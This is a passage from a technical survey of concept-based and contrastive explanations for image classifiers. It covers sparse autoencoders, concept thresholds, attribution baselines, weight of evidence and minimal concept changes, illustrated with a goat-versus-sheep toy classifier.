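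Here readers have to name the concepts themselves, and Grobrügge and colleagues tested whether they could. They showed 41 participants groups of image segments from ordinary classes such as zebra and police van. The participants called 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 46% for ACE and 50% for MCD, the method HU-MCD builds on. When participants also had to give each recognisable group in a question a different name, the figures fell to 61% for HU-MCD and 38% for both ACE and MCD.

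The advantage of such methods is that they can find concepts nobody would have listed. For the class "tailed frog", HU-MCD found human hands, presumably because people hold frogs up to be photographed. An analyst working from a list of frog parts would never have asked whether the label depended on the hands, though finding them does not show that it did.

### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the recent work uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a list of activations $a$ as a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

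$$z = \max(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat{a}$ close to $a$ while keeping the entries of $z$ small. Each entry, called a feature, is meant to stand for one concept, even where the neurons mix several. Training requires no concept labels, but someone has to name thousands of features afterwards.

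*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft. The autoencoder turns each list of 768 activations into 8,192 features. Sharma named features by looking at the 50 image patches that activated each most strongly, and found features for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None of the eight features chosen for closer study matched a single concept perfectly. The "rear landing gear" feature also responded to engines, and all 50 of its top patches came from Boeing 737s. Such a feature may be closer to "Boeing 737" than to "landing gear", in which case citing it would not explain why the classifier labelled an image a 737.

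Tests of whether the classifier uses these features gave mixed results. Blurring the area around a feature's strongest patch changed the predicted class in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area of the same size. But when Sharma set a feature to zero across the whole picture, the correct class's lead over its closest rival fell by only 0.11 on average, and the predicted class never changed. Sharma thinks the classifier spreads its evidence over many features. Blurring also removes everything else in the area, so the 22% figure may overstate how much the named feature matters.

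*Concept-SAE* (2025) observes that vision researchers using sparse autoencoders typically look at the images that strongly activate a feature, infer a meaning and stop there. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) automated this step by having a multimodal language model (one that accepts images) name features from examples. They then tested whether the model could use each name to predict which new images would activate the feature. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of "present" answers that are right with the share of real cases found. At the best settings, the scores were between about 65% and 71% for faces, tissue samples and satellite images, where random answers would give 50%. The same procedure scored 85% when it named linear detectors trained on labelled face attributes, and the true names scored 88%, so naming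 may not be the main difficulty. Many features probably don't correspond to anything that a short phrase can describe.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) directly compared features with human labels. One attribute often needs several features. For instance, "striped belly" may split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Klotz and colleagues therefore allowed up to three features per attribute and counted the attribute as present if any of them was active. This improved the match, but every autoencoder still matched the labels much less well than linear detectors trained on them.

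Klotz and colleagues also edited bird photographs so that only one attribute changed, such as a solid breast becoming spotted, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. (In 2023, Ramaswamy and colleagues had proposed generating such pictures.) Larger autoencoders often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. Some of the matches were therefore coincidences, which become more likely when there are more features to choose from. Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate number of features.

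People seem to notice the problem too. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) showed people a picture with six concepts, three from a sparse autoencoder and three from their own method, and asked which were relevant. People usually picked none or only one of the autoencoder's three. In one example, the autoencoder's concepts for a picture of a dog include "marley" and "petrol". The paper's own method did better, but it takes its names from the nearest text in a fixed vocabulary, so it still depends on someone's choice of words.

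Labelled examples still seem the safest source of concepts for an explanation that has to mention horns and wool, because the concepts have clear names and their detectors are more accurate. Clusters and sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts missing from the list of labels, such as the hands holding the frog.

### From a score to yes or no

All these sources produce a number for each concept, and a binary explanation needs a yes or a no. With a linear detector the natural rule is the side of the boundary on which the picture falls. If $w$ is the concept vector and $b$ an offset, the concept counts as present when

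$$w \cdot a + b > 0.$$

Suppose $b$ is −1.5. A picture with clear stripes has $w \cdot a = 2.1$, so $w \cdot a + b$ is 0.6 and stripes count as present. A picture with faint stripes has $w \cdot a = 1.4$, so the total is −0.1 and stripes count as absent.

The offset sets how striped a picture has to be to count as striped. Analysts usually train the detector on equal numbers of striped and plain pictures, which gives an offset suited to a collection where half the pictures are striped. If only 10% are, and the detector is a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier that outputs probabilities), the offset should fall by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Neither picture then counts as striped. Analysts can also choose the offset by other criteria. Meissen and colleagues chose the one that gave their linear detectors the best F1, and someone who would rather miss a concept than report one that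 is absent can choose a stricter offset.

For text prompts, a concept's score is a cosine similarity, and a positive raw similarity rarely shows that the concept is present. In tests by Yamauchi and colleagues, even randomly chosen descriptions had an average similarity of about 0.2, so a cut-off at zero would probably count nearly every concept as present. Subtracting the average image embedding first, as Kubaty and colleagues do, makes the sign more informative, because a positive value then means that the picture shows more of the concept than usual. This is still an odd meaning for "present", because a goat with rather small horns could be classed as having none.

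Sparse autoencoders set most features to exactly zero, so Klotz and colleagues count any value above zero as present instead of choosing a separate threshold. But most of their autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features in each picture, or an average of 32 per picture, and set the rest to zero. Faint stripes may therefore count as present in a plain picture and absent in a busy one, where other features are stronger.

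A flat boundary can also be the wrong shape. Crabbé and van der Schaar imagine a network that separates tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If the four classes sit at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite, straight lines can separate the animals from each other, but no single line can put both striped animals on one side. Their alternative compares a picture's activations $h$ with all the examples:

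$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^{-})$$

Here $h_n^{+}$ and $h_n^{-}$ are the activations of the examples with and without the concept, and $\kappa$ is large when two sets of activations are close. A positive $\rho$ means the picture's activations are closer to those of the striped examples, wherever those lie. In practice they train a classifier with a curved boundary, which serves much the same purpose with fewer comparisons.

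Curved boundaries detected concepts more accurately, especially in the later layers. On the bird pictures, the share of each species that fell inside a concept's region correlated at 0.86 with the true share. The score that Kim and colleagues introduced reached 0.52 and linked American crows with yellow wings. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that score measures whether more of a concept would raise the class's output, not how often the concept is present. Only a linear step follows the last layer, and no linear step can separate the two striped corners from the two plain ones. The classifier can therefore no longer use "stripes" as a single concept there, even though a curved detector can still identify them correctly.

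Any rule for deciding whether a concept is present discards how strongly it is present. The pictures that scored 0.6 and −0.1 get opposite answers, while one that scored 6 gets the same answer as the one that scored 0.6. The classifier uses this strength, so faint stripes may have added a little to the zebra logit and bold ones a lot, but the explanation either includes "has stripes" for both or leaves out the faint ones. A developer could leave scores near the cut-off undecided, but the explanation would then omit the concepts that are hardest to judge.

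Klotz and colleagues deliberately discard the strength of a feature. They regard it as a fault in the feature if its strength carries several meanings. A stronger response also doesn't always mean a clearer example. Meissen and colleagues mention a feature for pale staining in tissue samples that may respond most strongly to empty slides. On the tissue and satellite images, they got better feature names from moderately active examples than from the most active ones.

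### How often "present" is right

Take a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which means that it finds 90% of the pictures that have a concept and correctly rejects 90% of those that don't. Suppose that 10% of pictures have the concept. Out of 1,000 pictures, 100 have it and the detector finds 90 of them. The other 900 don't have it, but the detector reports it in 90 of those as well. It has then said "present" 180 times and been right half the time:

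$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

"Absent" labels are much more reliable, with only 10 of 820 wrong. For 90% of "present" labels to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise to almost 99%.

The result depends heavily on how common the concept is. With the frequencies that Ramaswamy and colleagues report for dogs, this detector would be right 55% of the time on Pascal and 4% of the time on ADE20k when it labels a dog "present". The published accuracy of a concept detector often comes from a test set with equal numbers of pictures with and without the concept, so it is a poor guide to how far to trust "present" in an explanation.

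Explanations of correct labels benefit from this dependence. If 80% of goats have horns, "has horns" is right 97% of the time for pictures of goats, and most of that confidence comes from knowing that the animal is a goat. But people most need the explanation when the classifier is wrong. If it has mistaken a hornless sheep for a goat, the detector still has a 10% chance of reporting horns, which would make the explanation false.

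Errors also add up across an explanation. If it makes five independent yes-or-no statements, each 90% reliable, the chance that all five are correct is $0.9^5$, or 59%. For all five to be correct 90% of the time, each would have to be about 98% reliable. With 17 concepts, the typical length that *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* reported for teapots and vases, the chance at 90% reliability is 17%. Real errors are rarely independent, because a blurred picture can mislead several detectors at once. Depending on how the errors overlap, the chance for five statements that are each 90% reliable can be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

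A detector that reads the classifier's own activations may report a concept that isn't in the picture. For example, it may report that a sheep has horns because a branch behind it activates the network as horns would. The statement "it has horns" is then false about the sheep but could help explain why the classifier labeled the image "goat". A reader who sees only that statement can't tell this case from an ordinary detector error.

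### When the arrangement of parts decides

Even perfect concept detectors would not be enough to distinguish some classes. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, trained a network that almost perfectly distinguished normal faces from "Picasso" faces, in which the eyes, nose and mouth have swapped places. Both classes contain the same parts, so no list of what is present or absent can separate them.

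The CoReX method adds relations between concepts. It treats each filter in the network's last convolutional layer as a possible concept and calculates how much each contributed to the label. Each filter detects one pattern anywhere in the image. CoReX keeps the filters whose contribution exceeds a cut-off, marks where each one's pattern lies in the picture, and records relations such as "above", "right of" or "overlaps". A rule-learning program then looks for logical rules that cover the pictures of one class and exclude those of the other. A person names the filters by looking at examples. One of the rules for teapots and vases is that a picture shows a teapot if a spout is to the right of a handle.

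The rules agreed with the network's labels on at least 98% of the pictures. Finzel and colleagues then tested whether the network needed the concepts in the rules. For the faces in the training set, switching off the 164 filters below the cut-off left the F1 score at 0.99, and switching off the 44 in the rules as well reduced it to 0.30. For teapots and vases, the score stayed at 1.00 in both cases. The network didn't need any of the concepts in the teapot rules, even though those rules matched its labels almost perfectly. One rule for a different set of faces relied on an artefact at the edge of the picture. When the researchers prohibited it, the program found other rules that fitted the network just as well except on one picture. Several sets of rules can therefore reproduce the same labels, so agreement alone doesn't show which concepts the network uses.

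The teapot rule shows two further difficulties with putting a relation into words. First, it holds only for teapots that face right, as Finzel and colleagues acknowledge, so a mirror image would need a different explanation. Second, the cut-off applies to how much a part contributed, not to whether it is visible. The network labelled one picture "teapot", but the rules did not, because the spout had contributed too little to count. An explanation based on this result would describe the teapot as having no spout, even if the reader could see one.

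Finzel and colleagues also asked four people with birdwatching experience to rank explanations for pairs of similar birds. They preferred heatmaps combined with verbal rules to either on its own, and also rated official species descriptions highly. They agreed with each other moderately well about sparrows but very little about blackbirds. The study had only four raters, who judged how useful the explanations were, so it is weak evidence that relations help people understand a classifier.

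A program can still treat a relation as a binary concept, since a statement like "the spout is opposite the handle" is either true or false. The vocabulary then grows quickly, because ten parts and eight directions already allow 360 statements. Checking a statement also requires finding both parts. If the detectors find each part 90% of the time, independently, they find both only 81% of the time, and the program must then determine the parts' relative position.

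## Scoring how much each concept separates the two classes

To explain why a classifier labeled a photograph "goat" rather than "sheep", each concept needs a score for how much it affected the choice between the two classes. The photograph may show horns, a beard and grass, but the grass may have made no difference. Most methods score a concept only by its effect on the goat logit, which doesn't measure how much the concept favors goat over sheep.

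### Why importance for one class misleads

A made-up classifier, small enough to check by hand, uses four yes-or-no concepts. Each class has one weight per concept and a constant (the bias), and its logit is the constant plus the weights of the concepts present.

| | Horns | Beard | Wool | Grass | Constant | Logit for the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goat | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
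| Sheep | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Goat minus sheep | 1.5 | 2 | −3.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 3 |

The picture has horns, a beard and grass but no wool, so the goat logit is 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4 and the sheep logit is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The margin is 3.

Horns raise the goat logit the most. In the bottom row, however, a beard does more than horns to separate goats from sheep, because it lowers the sheep logit while horns raise it slightly. Grass raises both logits by 0.5, so it does nothing to separate the two animals.

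Scores for one class can also change when the classifier's behaviour doesn't. Suppose someone adds 5 to the grass weight of every class. All the logits for a grassy picture rise by 5 and the probabilities stay the same, but grass now has the highest score for goat, at 5.5. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove that heatmaps whose values add up to a class's logit have the same problem. Any pattern can be added to the maps, as long as it is the same for every class, without changing the probabilities, so the goat map could highlight either the hillside or the horns. Subtracting the sheep map from the goat map removes the added pattern.

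The same subtraction works for weights. In most classifiers, each logit comes from the last activations and one row of weights. A choice between two classes therefore involves only two rows, however many classes there are, as *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) points out for classifiers of text. If $c_i$ is 1 when concept $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the margin of the small classifier is

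$$M(c) = (b_{\text{goat}} - b_{\text{sheep}}) + \sum_i (w_{\text{goat},i} - w_{\text{sheep},i})\, c_i.$$

Another remedy is to explain the goat probability instead of the goat logit. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) notes that this already gives a weighted contrast with the other classes. The derivative shows why:

$$\frac{\partial p_{\text{goat}}}{\partial c_i} = p_{\text{goat}}\left(\frac{\partial z_{\text{goat}}}{\partial c_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial c_i}\right)$$

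The sum is the concept's average effect on all the logits, weighted by the probability of each class, so the extra 5 for grass cancels. But the resulting score has two problems that the margin avoids. First, it compares goat with a mixture of classes. If ibex has most of the remaining probability, the score mostly compares goat with ibex, even when the reader asked about sheep. Second, the scores shrink as the classifier becomes more certain. If goat and sheep are the only classes and the margin is 3, the goat probability is 0.95, and a small change in the margin changes that probability by only 0.045 times as much.

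### Contrastive concept importance

In a real network, nobody has supplied a weight for horns. The method of Visser and colleagues, contrastive concept importance, computes a comparable score from the activations. It starts with matrix factorisation. For the class "beagle", they collect the activations of many pictures or crops as the rows of a matrix $A$ and approximate it by a product of two smaller matrices:

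$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept one crop contains. None of the numbers can be negative, so the program can build each set of activations only by adding concepts. Visser and colleagues use ten concepts per class. For a new photograph, they keep $W$ fixed and find the amounts $u$ that best rebuild its activations.

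The rebuilt activations pass through the rest of the network, which makes the margin a function of the ten amounts, $\hat{M}(u)$. To divide it among the concepts, Visser and colleagues use integrated gradients. This technique starts from a baseline $u'$, moves in a straight line to the picture's own amounts $u$, and accumulates each concept's effect along the way:

$$\text{score}_i = (u_i - u'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat{M}\big(u' + \alpha\,(u - u')\big)}{\partial u_i}\, d\alpha$$

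Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance covered, and the derivative is the rate at which the margin changes with concept $i$ at that point.

Accumulating along the path matters when concepts interact. Suppose horns and a beard together add 4 to the margin, but neither adds anything without the other, so that $M = 4 \times \text{horns} \times \text{beard}$. Removing either one loses all 4, so a score based on removal would give each a score of 4, for a total of 8. Along the path from neither to both, the slope for each concept grows steadily from 0 to 4 and averages 2, so each gets 2 and the total is 4. In general, scores accumulated along the path add up to the difference between the margin at the picture and the margin at the baseline.

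Visser and colleagues work at the penultimate layer, where only a linear step remains before the logits. The slopes are constant there, so a concept's score is its change from the baseline times the difference between its slopes for the two logits. Scores for the small classifier are calculated the same way, except that a concept's amount can only be 0 or 1.

Integrated gradients also give each score a sign, which shows which class the concept favours. CRAFT, the method that Visser and colleagues build on, scores concepts by how much they make the output vary, so its scores are never negative and can't show this. Visser and colleagues average the scores over many pictures, once with the signs and once without. A concept that favours beagle in half the pictures and foxhound in the other half would have a signed average near zero, and only the unsigned average would show that it mattered.

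Each score is a sum, $P_i + Q_i$, where $P_i$ is the concept's effect on the beagle logit and $Q_i$ is its effect on the foxhound logit with the sign reversed, so that lowering the foxhound logit counts in beagle's favour. Suppose one concept raises the beagle logit by 1.8 and the foxhound logit by 1.5, and another raises the beagle logit by 0.2 and lowers the foxhound logit by 0.1. Both score 0.3, but the first is strong evidence for a hound of either breed, whereas the second is weak evidence for beagle over foxhound.

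When beagles were compared with English foxhounds, several important concepts were shared. The concept that ranked high for beagle in general but barely separated the two breeds was also partly shared. In the comparison with Rhodesian ridgebacks, that concept still raised both logits, but it raised the beagle logit more. Several other concepts raised the beagle logit and either barely changed the ridgeback logit or slightly lowered it.

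The factorisation loses information, so the scores divide the margin computed from the rebuilt activations, not the true margin. If the true margin is 1.7 and the rebuilt one is 1.2, no concept accounts for the remaining 0.5. Visser and colleagues therefore advise caution about the exact sizes of the scores and rely more on their order and sign.

### The baseline decides whether an absence can appear

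For their baseline, Visser and colleagues set every amount to zero, which stands for the absence of all concepts. This seems the natural choice, but it rules out half of the goat sentence. In the small classifier, a concept's score is its weight difference times its change from the baseline:

$$\text{score}_i = (w_{\text{goat},i} - w_{\text{sheep},i})\,(c_i - c'_i)$$

If neither the baseline nor the picture has wool, the change is zero, so wool scores 0 even though it has the largest weight difference. If the baseline is instead a typical sheep, with only wool and grass, the missing wool scores 3.5.

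| Baseline | Margin at the baseline | Horns | Beard | Wool (absent) | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts absent | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Typical sheep: wool, grass | −4 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Horned sheep: horns, wool, grass | −2.5 | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Typical goat: horns, beard, grass | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row uses the same picture, classifier and pair of classes. If the baseline has all concepts absent, the explanation can include the beard and the horns but never the missing wool. If the baseline is a typical sheep, the missing wool is the largest single reason and accounts for half of the total. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether an explanation can include absent concepts, regardless of their effects.

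A sheep baseline also leaves out irrelevant absences, such as the goat's lack of wheels, which scores 0 because the sheep has none either. The same rule applies to concepts that are present. When the goat is compared with the horned sheep, horns are left out because both animals have them, just as syphilis explained nothing in Lipton's example when both patients had it.

Visser and colleagues' published version cannot explain a classification by a concept's absence, since a concept with an amount of zero always scores zero. Changing the baseline would solve only part of the problem, because their ten concepts come from beagle pictures and may not include a pattern that only foxhounds have. An explanation that says "has no wool" would need both a different baseline and a concept drawn from foxhounds or from both breeds, which their definition also allows.

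Pixel heatmaps have the same problem. *IG2* (2024) notes that with an all-black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit even when the prediction depends on it. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) adds that a feature with a high score under one baseline can be irrelevant under another. Several methods therefore use an image of the other class as the baseline, much like scoring a goat's concepts relative to a sheep's. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) uses a counterfactual version of the same picture. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) generates such versions for medical images and can average the scores over 50 of them.

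Other baselines fall between an empty picture and a sheep. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that averages over the training pictures. If half of them show wool, the absence of wool scores 1.75 in the small classifier. But in a collection with 1,000 classes, perhaps 1% of the pictures show wool, and its absence would score only 0.035. The average picture is therefore a poor baseline for contrasting two classes, because few of the concepts that distinguish them are common in the whole collection.

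A network's activations can represent "nothing there" in several ways. *Best of both worlds* (2021), an earlier method that applied integrated gradients to concepts, considers the activations produced by a black image, a white image, random noise and an average image, as well as activations chosen to make the network as undecided as possible. All of these differ from setting the activations to zero. Most of the paper's reported results use the white image.

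*IG2* sets three requirements for a counterfactual baseline that can also guide the choice of sheep. The classifier should assign the baseline to the other class, and the baseline should look like the training data and resemble the picture being explained. A typical sheep easily meets the first two requirements. The third favours a sheep that resembles the goat, perhaps with horns and on the same kind of hillside, which shortens the explanation because more concepts match. But a shorn sheep would again remove the wool from the explanation, so the person choosing has to decide which sheep the reader has in mind.

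*The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that, in general, the person asking must choose the reference, or baseline, deliberately, because it determines which contrastive question the scores answer. The margin determines which two labels to compare, and the baseline determines which other picture to compare this one with. The phrase "rather than a sheep" specifies only the labels, so the baseline still has to be chosen.

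Hesse and colleagues suggest scoring a sheep picture for "goat", which differs slightly from using a sheep baseline. In the small classifier, scoring a typical sheep against a baseline with all concepts absent gives wool −3.5 on the margin, the same number as with the sheep baseline but with the opposite sign. In a real network, the sizes of the two scores can also differ, because the effect of wool may depend on what else is in the picture.

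Another problem with yes-or-no concepts is that the path integrated gradients follows passes through pictures that are half horned and half woolly, which don't exist. *Baseline Shapley*, one of the methods in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), avoids this by giving each concept either its value in the picture or its value in the baseline. It switches the concepts from one to the other in every possible order and averages the change that each makes. For the horns and beard that work only together, this also gives 2 each. The number of combinations doubles with each added concept and reaches 1,024 with ten, but that is still manageable for the short vocabularies that suit a one-sentence explanation.

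### Weight of evidence

Weight of evidence can score an absence without any baseline. The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce in 1878, and the statistician I. J. Good popularised it from 1950 onwards. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, turned it into a way of explaining classifiers. For an observation $e$ and two classes, it is the logarithm of a ratio of likelihoods:

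$$\text{woe}(\text{goat}/\text{sheep} : e) = \ln \frac{P(e \mid \text{goat})}{P(e \mid \text{sheep})}$$

Suppose 80% of goat pictures and 20% of sheep pictures show horns. Seeing horns then has a weight of $\ln 4$, or 1.39, in favour of goat. If 5% of goat pictures and 90% of sheep pictures show wool, seeing no wool has a weight of $\ln(0.95/0.10)$, or 2.25, in favour of goat. A concept's absence gets its own score, just as its presence does. Here only the missing wool exceeds 2, the threshold above which Good suggested treating a weight as worth noticing.

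Bayes' rule connects these weights to the margin:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{goat} \mid e)}{P(\text{sheep} \mid e)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{goat})}{P(\text{sheep})} + \text{woe}(\text{goat}/\text{sheep} : e)$$

If $e$ covers everything in the picture, the left side is the margin. The first term on the right measures how common the two classes are before seeing the picture. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues consider showing this term separately an advantage, because people, including experts, often neglect how common things are.

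The weights of several concepts can be added together, but the program has to calculate each weight given the concepts it has already considered. If horns and beards nearly always occur together, whichever the program considers first gets nearly all of their combined weight. A program can avoid this dependence on order by assuming that concepts occur independently within each class, but when they don't, it counts the same evidence twice.

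A neural network doesn't calculate these likelihoods, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate them from pictures sorted by the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones. The scores therefore depend on the model's predictions but may not reflect how it makes them. If the pictures it labels "goat" usually show rocks, rocks get a high weight even if the model uses only the horns. The margin-based scores avoid this problem because they measure how the logits change when the concept changes.

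Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that in a logistic regression, a feature's weight of evidence equals its weight times its value, provided the features don't interact and the constant reflects only how common the classes are. With concepts coded as 1 and 0, missing wool would again score 0. Calculated from the likelihoods, the score is 2.25 if wool is absent and −2.89 if it is present. A logistic regression with the same probabilities would give wool a weight of −5.14, the difference between those scores, and would include the 2.25 in its constant. The model therefore still contains the evidence from an absence, but looking only at the concepts that are present won't reveal it.

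Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also handle large numbers of classes by ruling them out in stages. To explain a diagnosis of flu, their program might first contrast viral with bacterial diseases, then flu with other viral diseases. If no natural grouping exists, it splits the remaining classes roughly in half at each step, so 1,000 classes take about ten steps. Together the steps rule out every alternative, but there may be no single step that makes the comparison the reader asked for.

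*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) applies weight of evidence to concepts in images of skin lesions. One version uses 12 named concepts, such as "irregular streaks", and the other uses numbered concepts from a matrix factorisation. The user picks one of seven diagnoses and sees how much each concept counts for or against it. These scores come from a weight-of-evidence model that replaces the classifier's last layer, so they describe the modified classifier and explain the original only to the extent that the two agree.

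### Contrasting concepts is not contrasting classes

Relative concept vectors compare concepts with each other rather than classes. Kim and colleagues introduced them for related concepts such as brown and black hair, whose ordinary concept vectors overlap. To build one, the analyst separates striped pictures from dotted ones, for example, instead of from random ones. A picture's position along the resulting vector shows which texture it resembles more. With three textures, the analyst can separate each from the other two combined. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) uses only relative vectors, partly because a flat boundary is more likely to separate two distinct concepts than to separate one concept from everything else.

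The usual next step is to test whether moving towards "striped" raises the zebra logit. This test contrasts two concepts but explains only one class. To explain why the classifier predicts zebra rather than horse, we subtract the effect on the horse logit from the effect on the zebra logit. An ordinary concept vector for stripes is enough to calculate this difference.

However, Kim and colleagues' summary score is not enough to measure how much a concept separates two classes, because it is only the share of a class's pictures in which a small step towards the concept raises that class's logit. Suppose a step towards stripes always raises the zebra logit by 2 and the horse logit by 0.1. The shares are both 100%, so their difference is zero, even though stripes strongly favour zebra. The change in the horse logit therefore has to be subtracted from the change in the zebra logit on each picture,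 before the results are summarised.

A relative vector from wool to horns would also make it unclear which change increased the margin, because a step along it adds horns and removes wool at once. Two ordinary vectors are better for an explanation that lists horns and wool as separate reasons.

### Comparing two collections of pictures

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* describes an algorithm that selects contrasting activations before extracting concepts. Herdt and Otero Baguer take up to 60 pictures that the model labels "malamute" and as many that it labels "husky", whether or not the labels are correct. At one hidden layer, every position in a picture has its own list of activations. The algorithm keeps only the positions whose contribution to the picture's label was at least a quarter of the largest in that picture.

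These contributions concern one class at a time and serve only as a filter. The contrast comes from a linear classifier that learns to separate the remaining malamute activations from the husky ones. If $w$ and $b$ are its weights and constant, the algorithm then rescales the activations $x$ at each position of the malamute pictures:

$$x' = \max(0,\ w \cdot x + b)\; x$$

Positions on the husky side of the boundary become zero, and those far on the malamute side count most. Matrix factorisation reduces the result to six concepts, each shown as the image crops that match it best. In one example, the malamute concepts included dog feet on grass, grass by itself and what looked like the tops of human heads. None of these appeared when Herdt and Otero Baguer explained malamute on its own.

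The new linear classifier is not part of the network, so a high score for grass doesn't prove that the later layers use grass to choose between the two classes. The filter makes this more likely but doesn't prove it either, because grass may have contributed equally to both logits. The algorithm also finds only concepts that are present. To learn what malamutes lack, one has to swap the two classes and treat the husky concepts it finds as absent from malamutes.

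*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* compares just two pictures. Given a teapot picture, for example, the algorithm searches the correctly classified vase pictures for the one with the most similar activations. It then calculates how much each of the 512 filters in a late layer contributed to each picture's label, ranks the filters for each picture, and keeps those within a chosen range, such as the strongest ones that together account for a quarter of the total. It discards filters that appear on both lists. The filters only on the teapot's list become the concepts the teapot picture "contains", and those only on the vase's list become the concepts it "does not contain".

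This also identifies absent concepts automatically, because the vase has the same role as the typical sheep. Suppose the small classifier is used with a horned, woolly sheep on grass and no cut-off. The goat's list is then horns, beard and grass, and the sheep's is wool, horns and grass. Removing the shared concepts leaves "contains a beard and does not contain wool", the same two concepts that the horned-sheep baseline selected.

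The cut-off can make the explanation misleading. Suppose the algorithm keeps only the strongest concepts that together make up at least half of each picture's total. It keeps horns for the goat, with 2 out of 4, and wool for the sheep, with 3 out of 4. The explanation is now "contains horns and does not contain wool", although the sheep has horns too. The algorithm dropped the sheep's horns because they contributed too little to the label "sheep".

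The two lists also measure contributions to different labels, and the program never subtracts one logit from the other for the same image. A filter that supports teapot very strongly and vase only weakly is dropped if it appears in both lists, even though it may have determined the prediction. Before building the lists, the algorithm retrains the network to choose only between teapots and vases, so its explanation applies to a two-class model, which may rely on different concepts from the original 1,000-class network.

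## Finding the smallest change of concepts that changes the class

A score tells the reader how much a concept contributes, but not which changes would be enough to turn a goat into a sheep. In the small made-up classifier used to compare scores, grass has no effect on the choice, and the margin between goat and sheep is

$$M = -0.5 + 1.5 \times \text{horns} + 2 \times \text{beard} - 3.5 \times \text{wool},$$

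where each concept counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The picture has horns and a beard but no wool, so its margin is 3. Removing the beard lowers the margin to 1, and removing the horns lowers it to 1.5, so the label is still "goat" in both cases. Removing both gives −0.5, and the label becomes "sheep". Adding wool and changing nothing else also gives −0.5.

The picture therefore has two minimal change sets, {add wool} and {remove horns, remove beard}. Each changes the class, but only if all of its changes are made. With four concepts, trying all 16 combinations is enough to find these sets. A vocabulary of 300 concepts has about $10^{90}$ combinations, so a program needs a better way to search.

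### Pertinent negatives

Dhurandhar and colleagues searched for small changes to pixels before others did so for concepts. Their pertinent negatives are features whose absence the label depends on, so the program may add to the picture but not take anything away. For white digits on a black background, this means that pixels can become brighter but not darker. If $x_0$ is the picture and $\delta$ the addition, the program minimises

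$$c\, f(x_0, \delta) + \beta \lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma \lVert x_0 + \delta - \text{AE}(x_0 + \delta)\rVert_2^2.$$

The two middle terms keep the addition small. The first of them, a sum of absolute values, also pushes the change in most pixels to exactly zero. The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a network trained to compress pictures and rebuild them. The AE rebuilds unfamiliar pictures badly, so this term penalizes additions that don't look like parts of digits.

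The first term makes the label change:

$$f(x_0, \delta) = \max\Big\{ z_{t}(x_0+\delta) - \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x_0+\delta),\ -\kappa \Big\}$$

Here $t$ is the predicted class and $z_i$ is the score of class $i$. The term falls as the predicted class's score drops relative to that of the highest-scoring other class, and stops falling once the predicted class is behind by $\kappa$, which the user sets. Since the highest-scoring other class can be any class, the program may explain why a digit is a 3 rather than a 5 when the reader wanted to know why it isn't an 8.

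A second search finds the pertinent positive, the smallest part of the picture that still gets the same label when everything else is blank. In the small classifier, the pertinent negative is wool, and either horns or a beard can be the pertinent positive. This already gives explanations like "goat, because it has a beard and has no wool". But the search for pertinent negatives only adds concepts, so it can't find the other change set, which removes the horns and beard. The pertinent positive is also a weak guarantee, because horns alone are enough for "goat" on an otherwise empty picture, but not if someone adds wool.

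It is also hard to define what is present using pixels. For colour pictures, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as blank and any departure from it as a feature. By that rule, most of a white goat in snow would count as absent.

### Fault-lines

*CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) searches for concepts instead of pixels. It defines a fault-line as the smallest set of concepts to add to or delete from a picture so that the classifier changes its answer to a specified alternative class. *CX-ToM*, from the same group, describes the algorithm in three steps.

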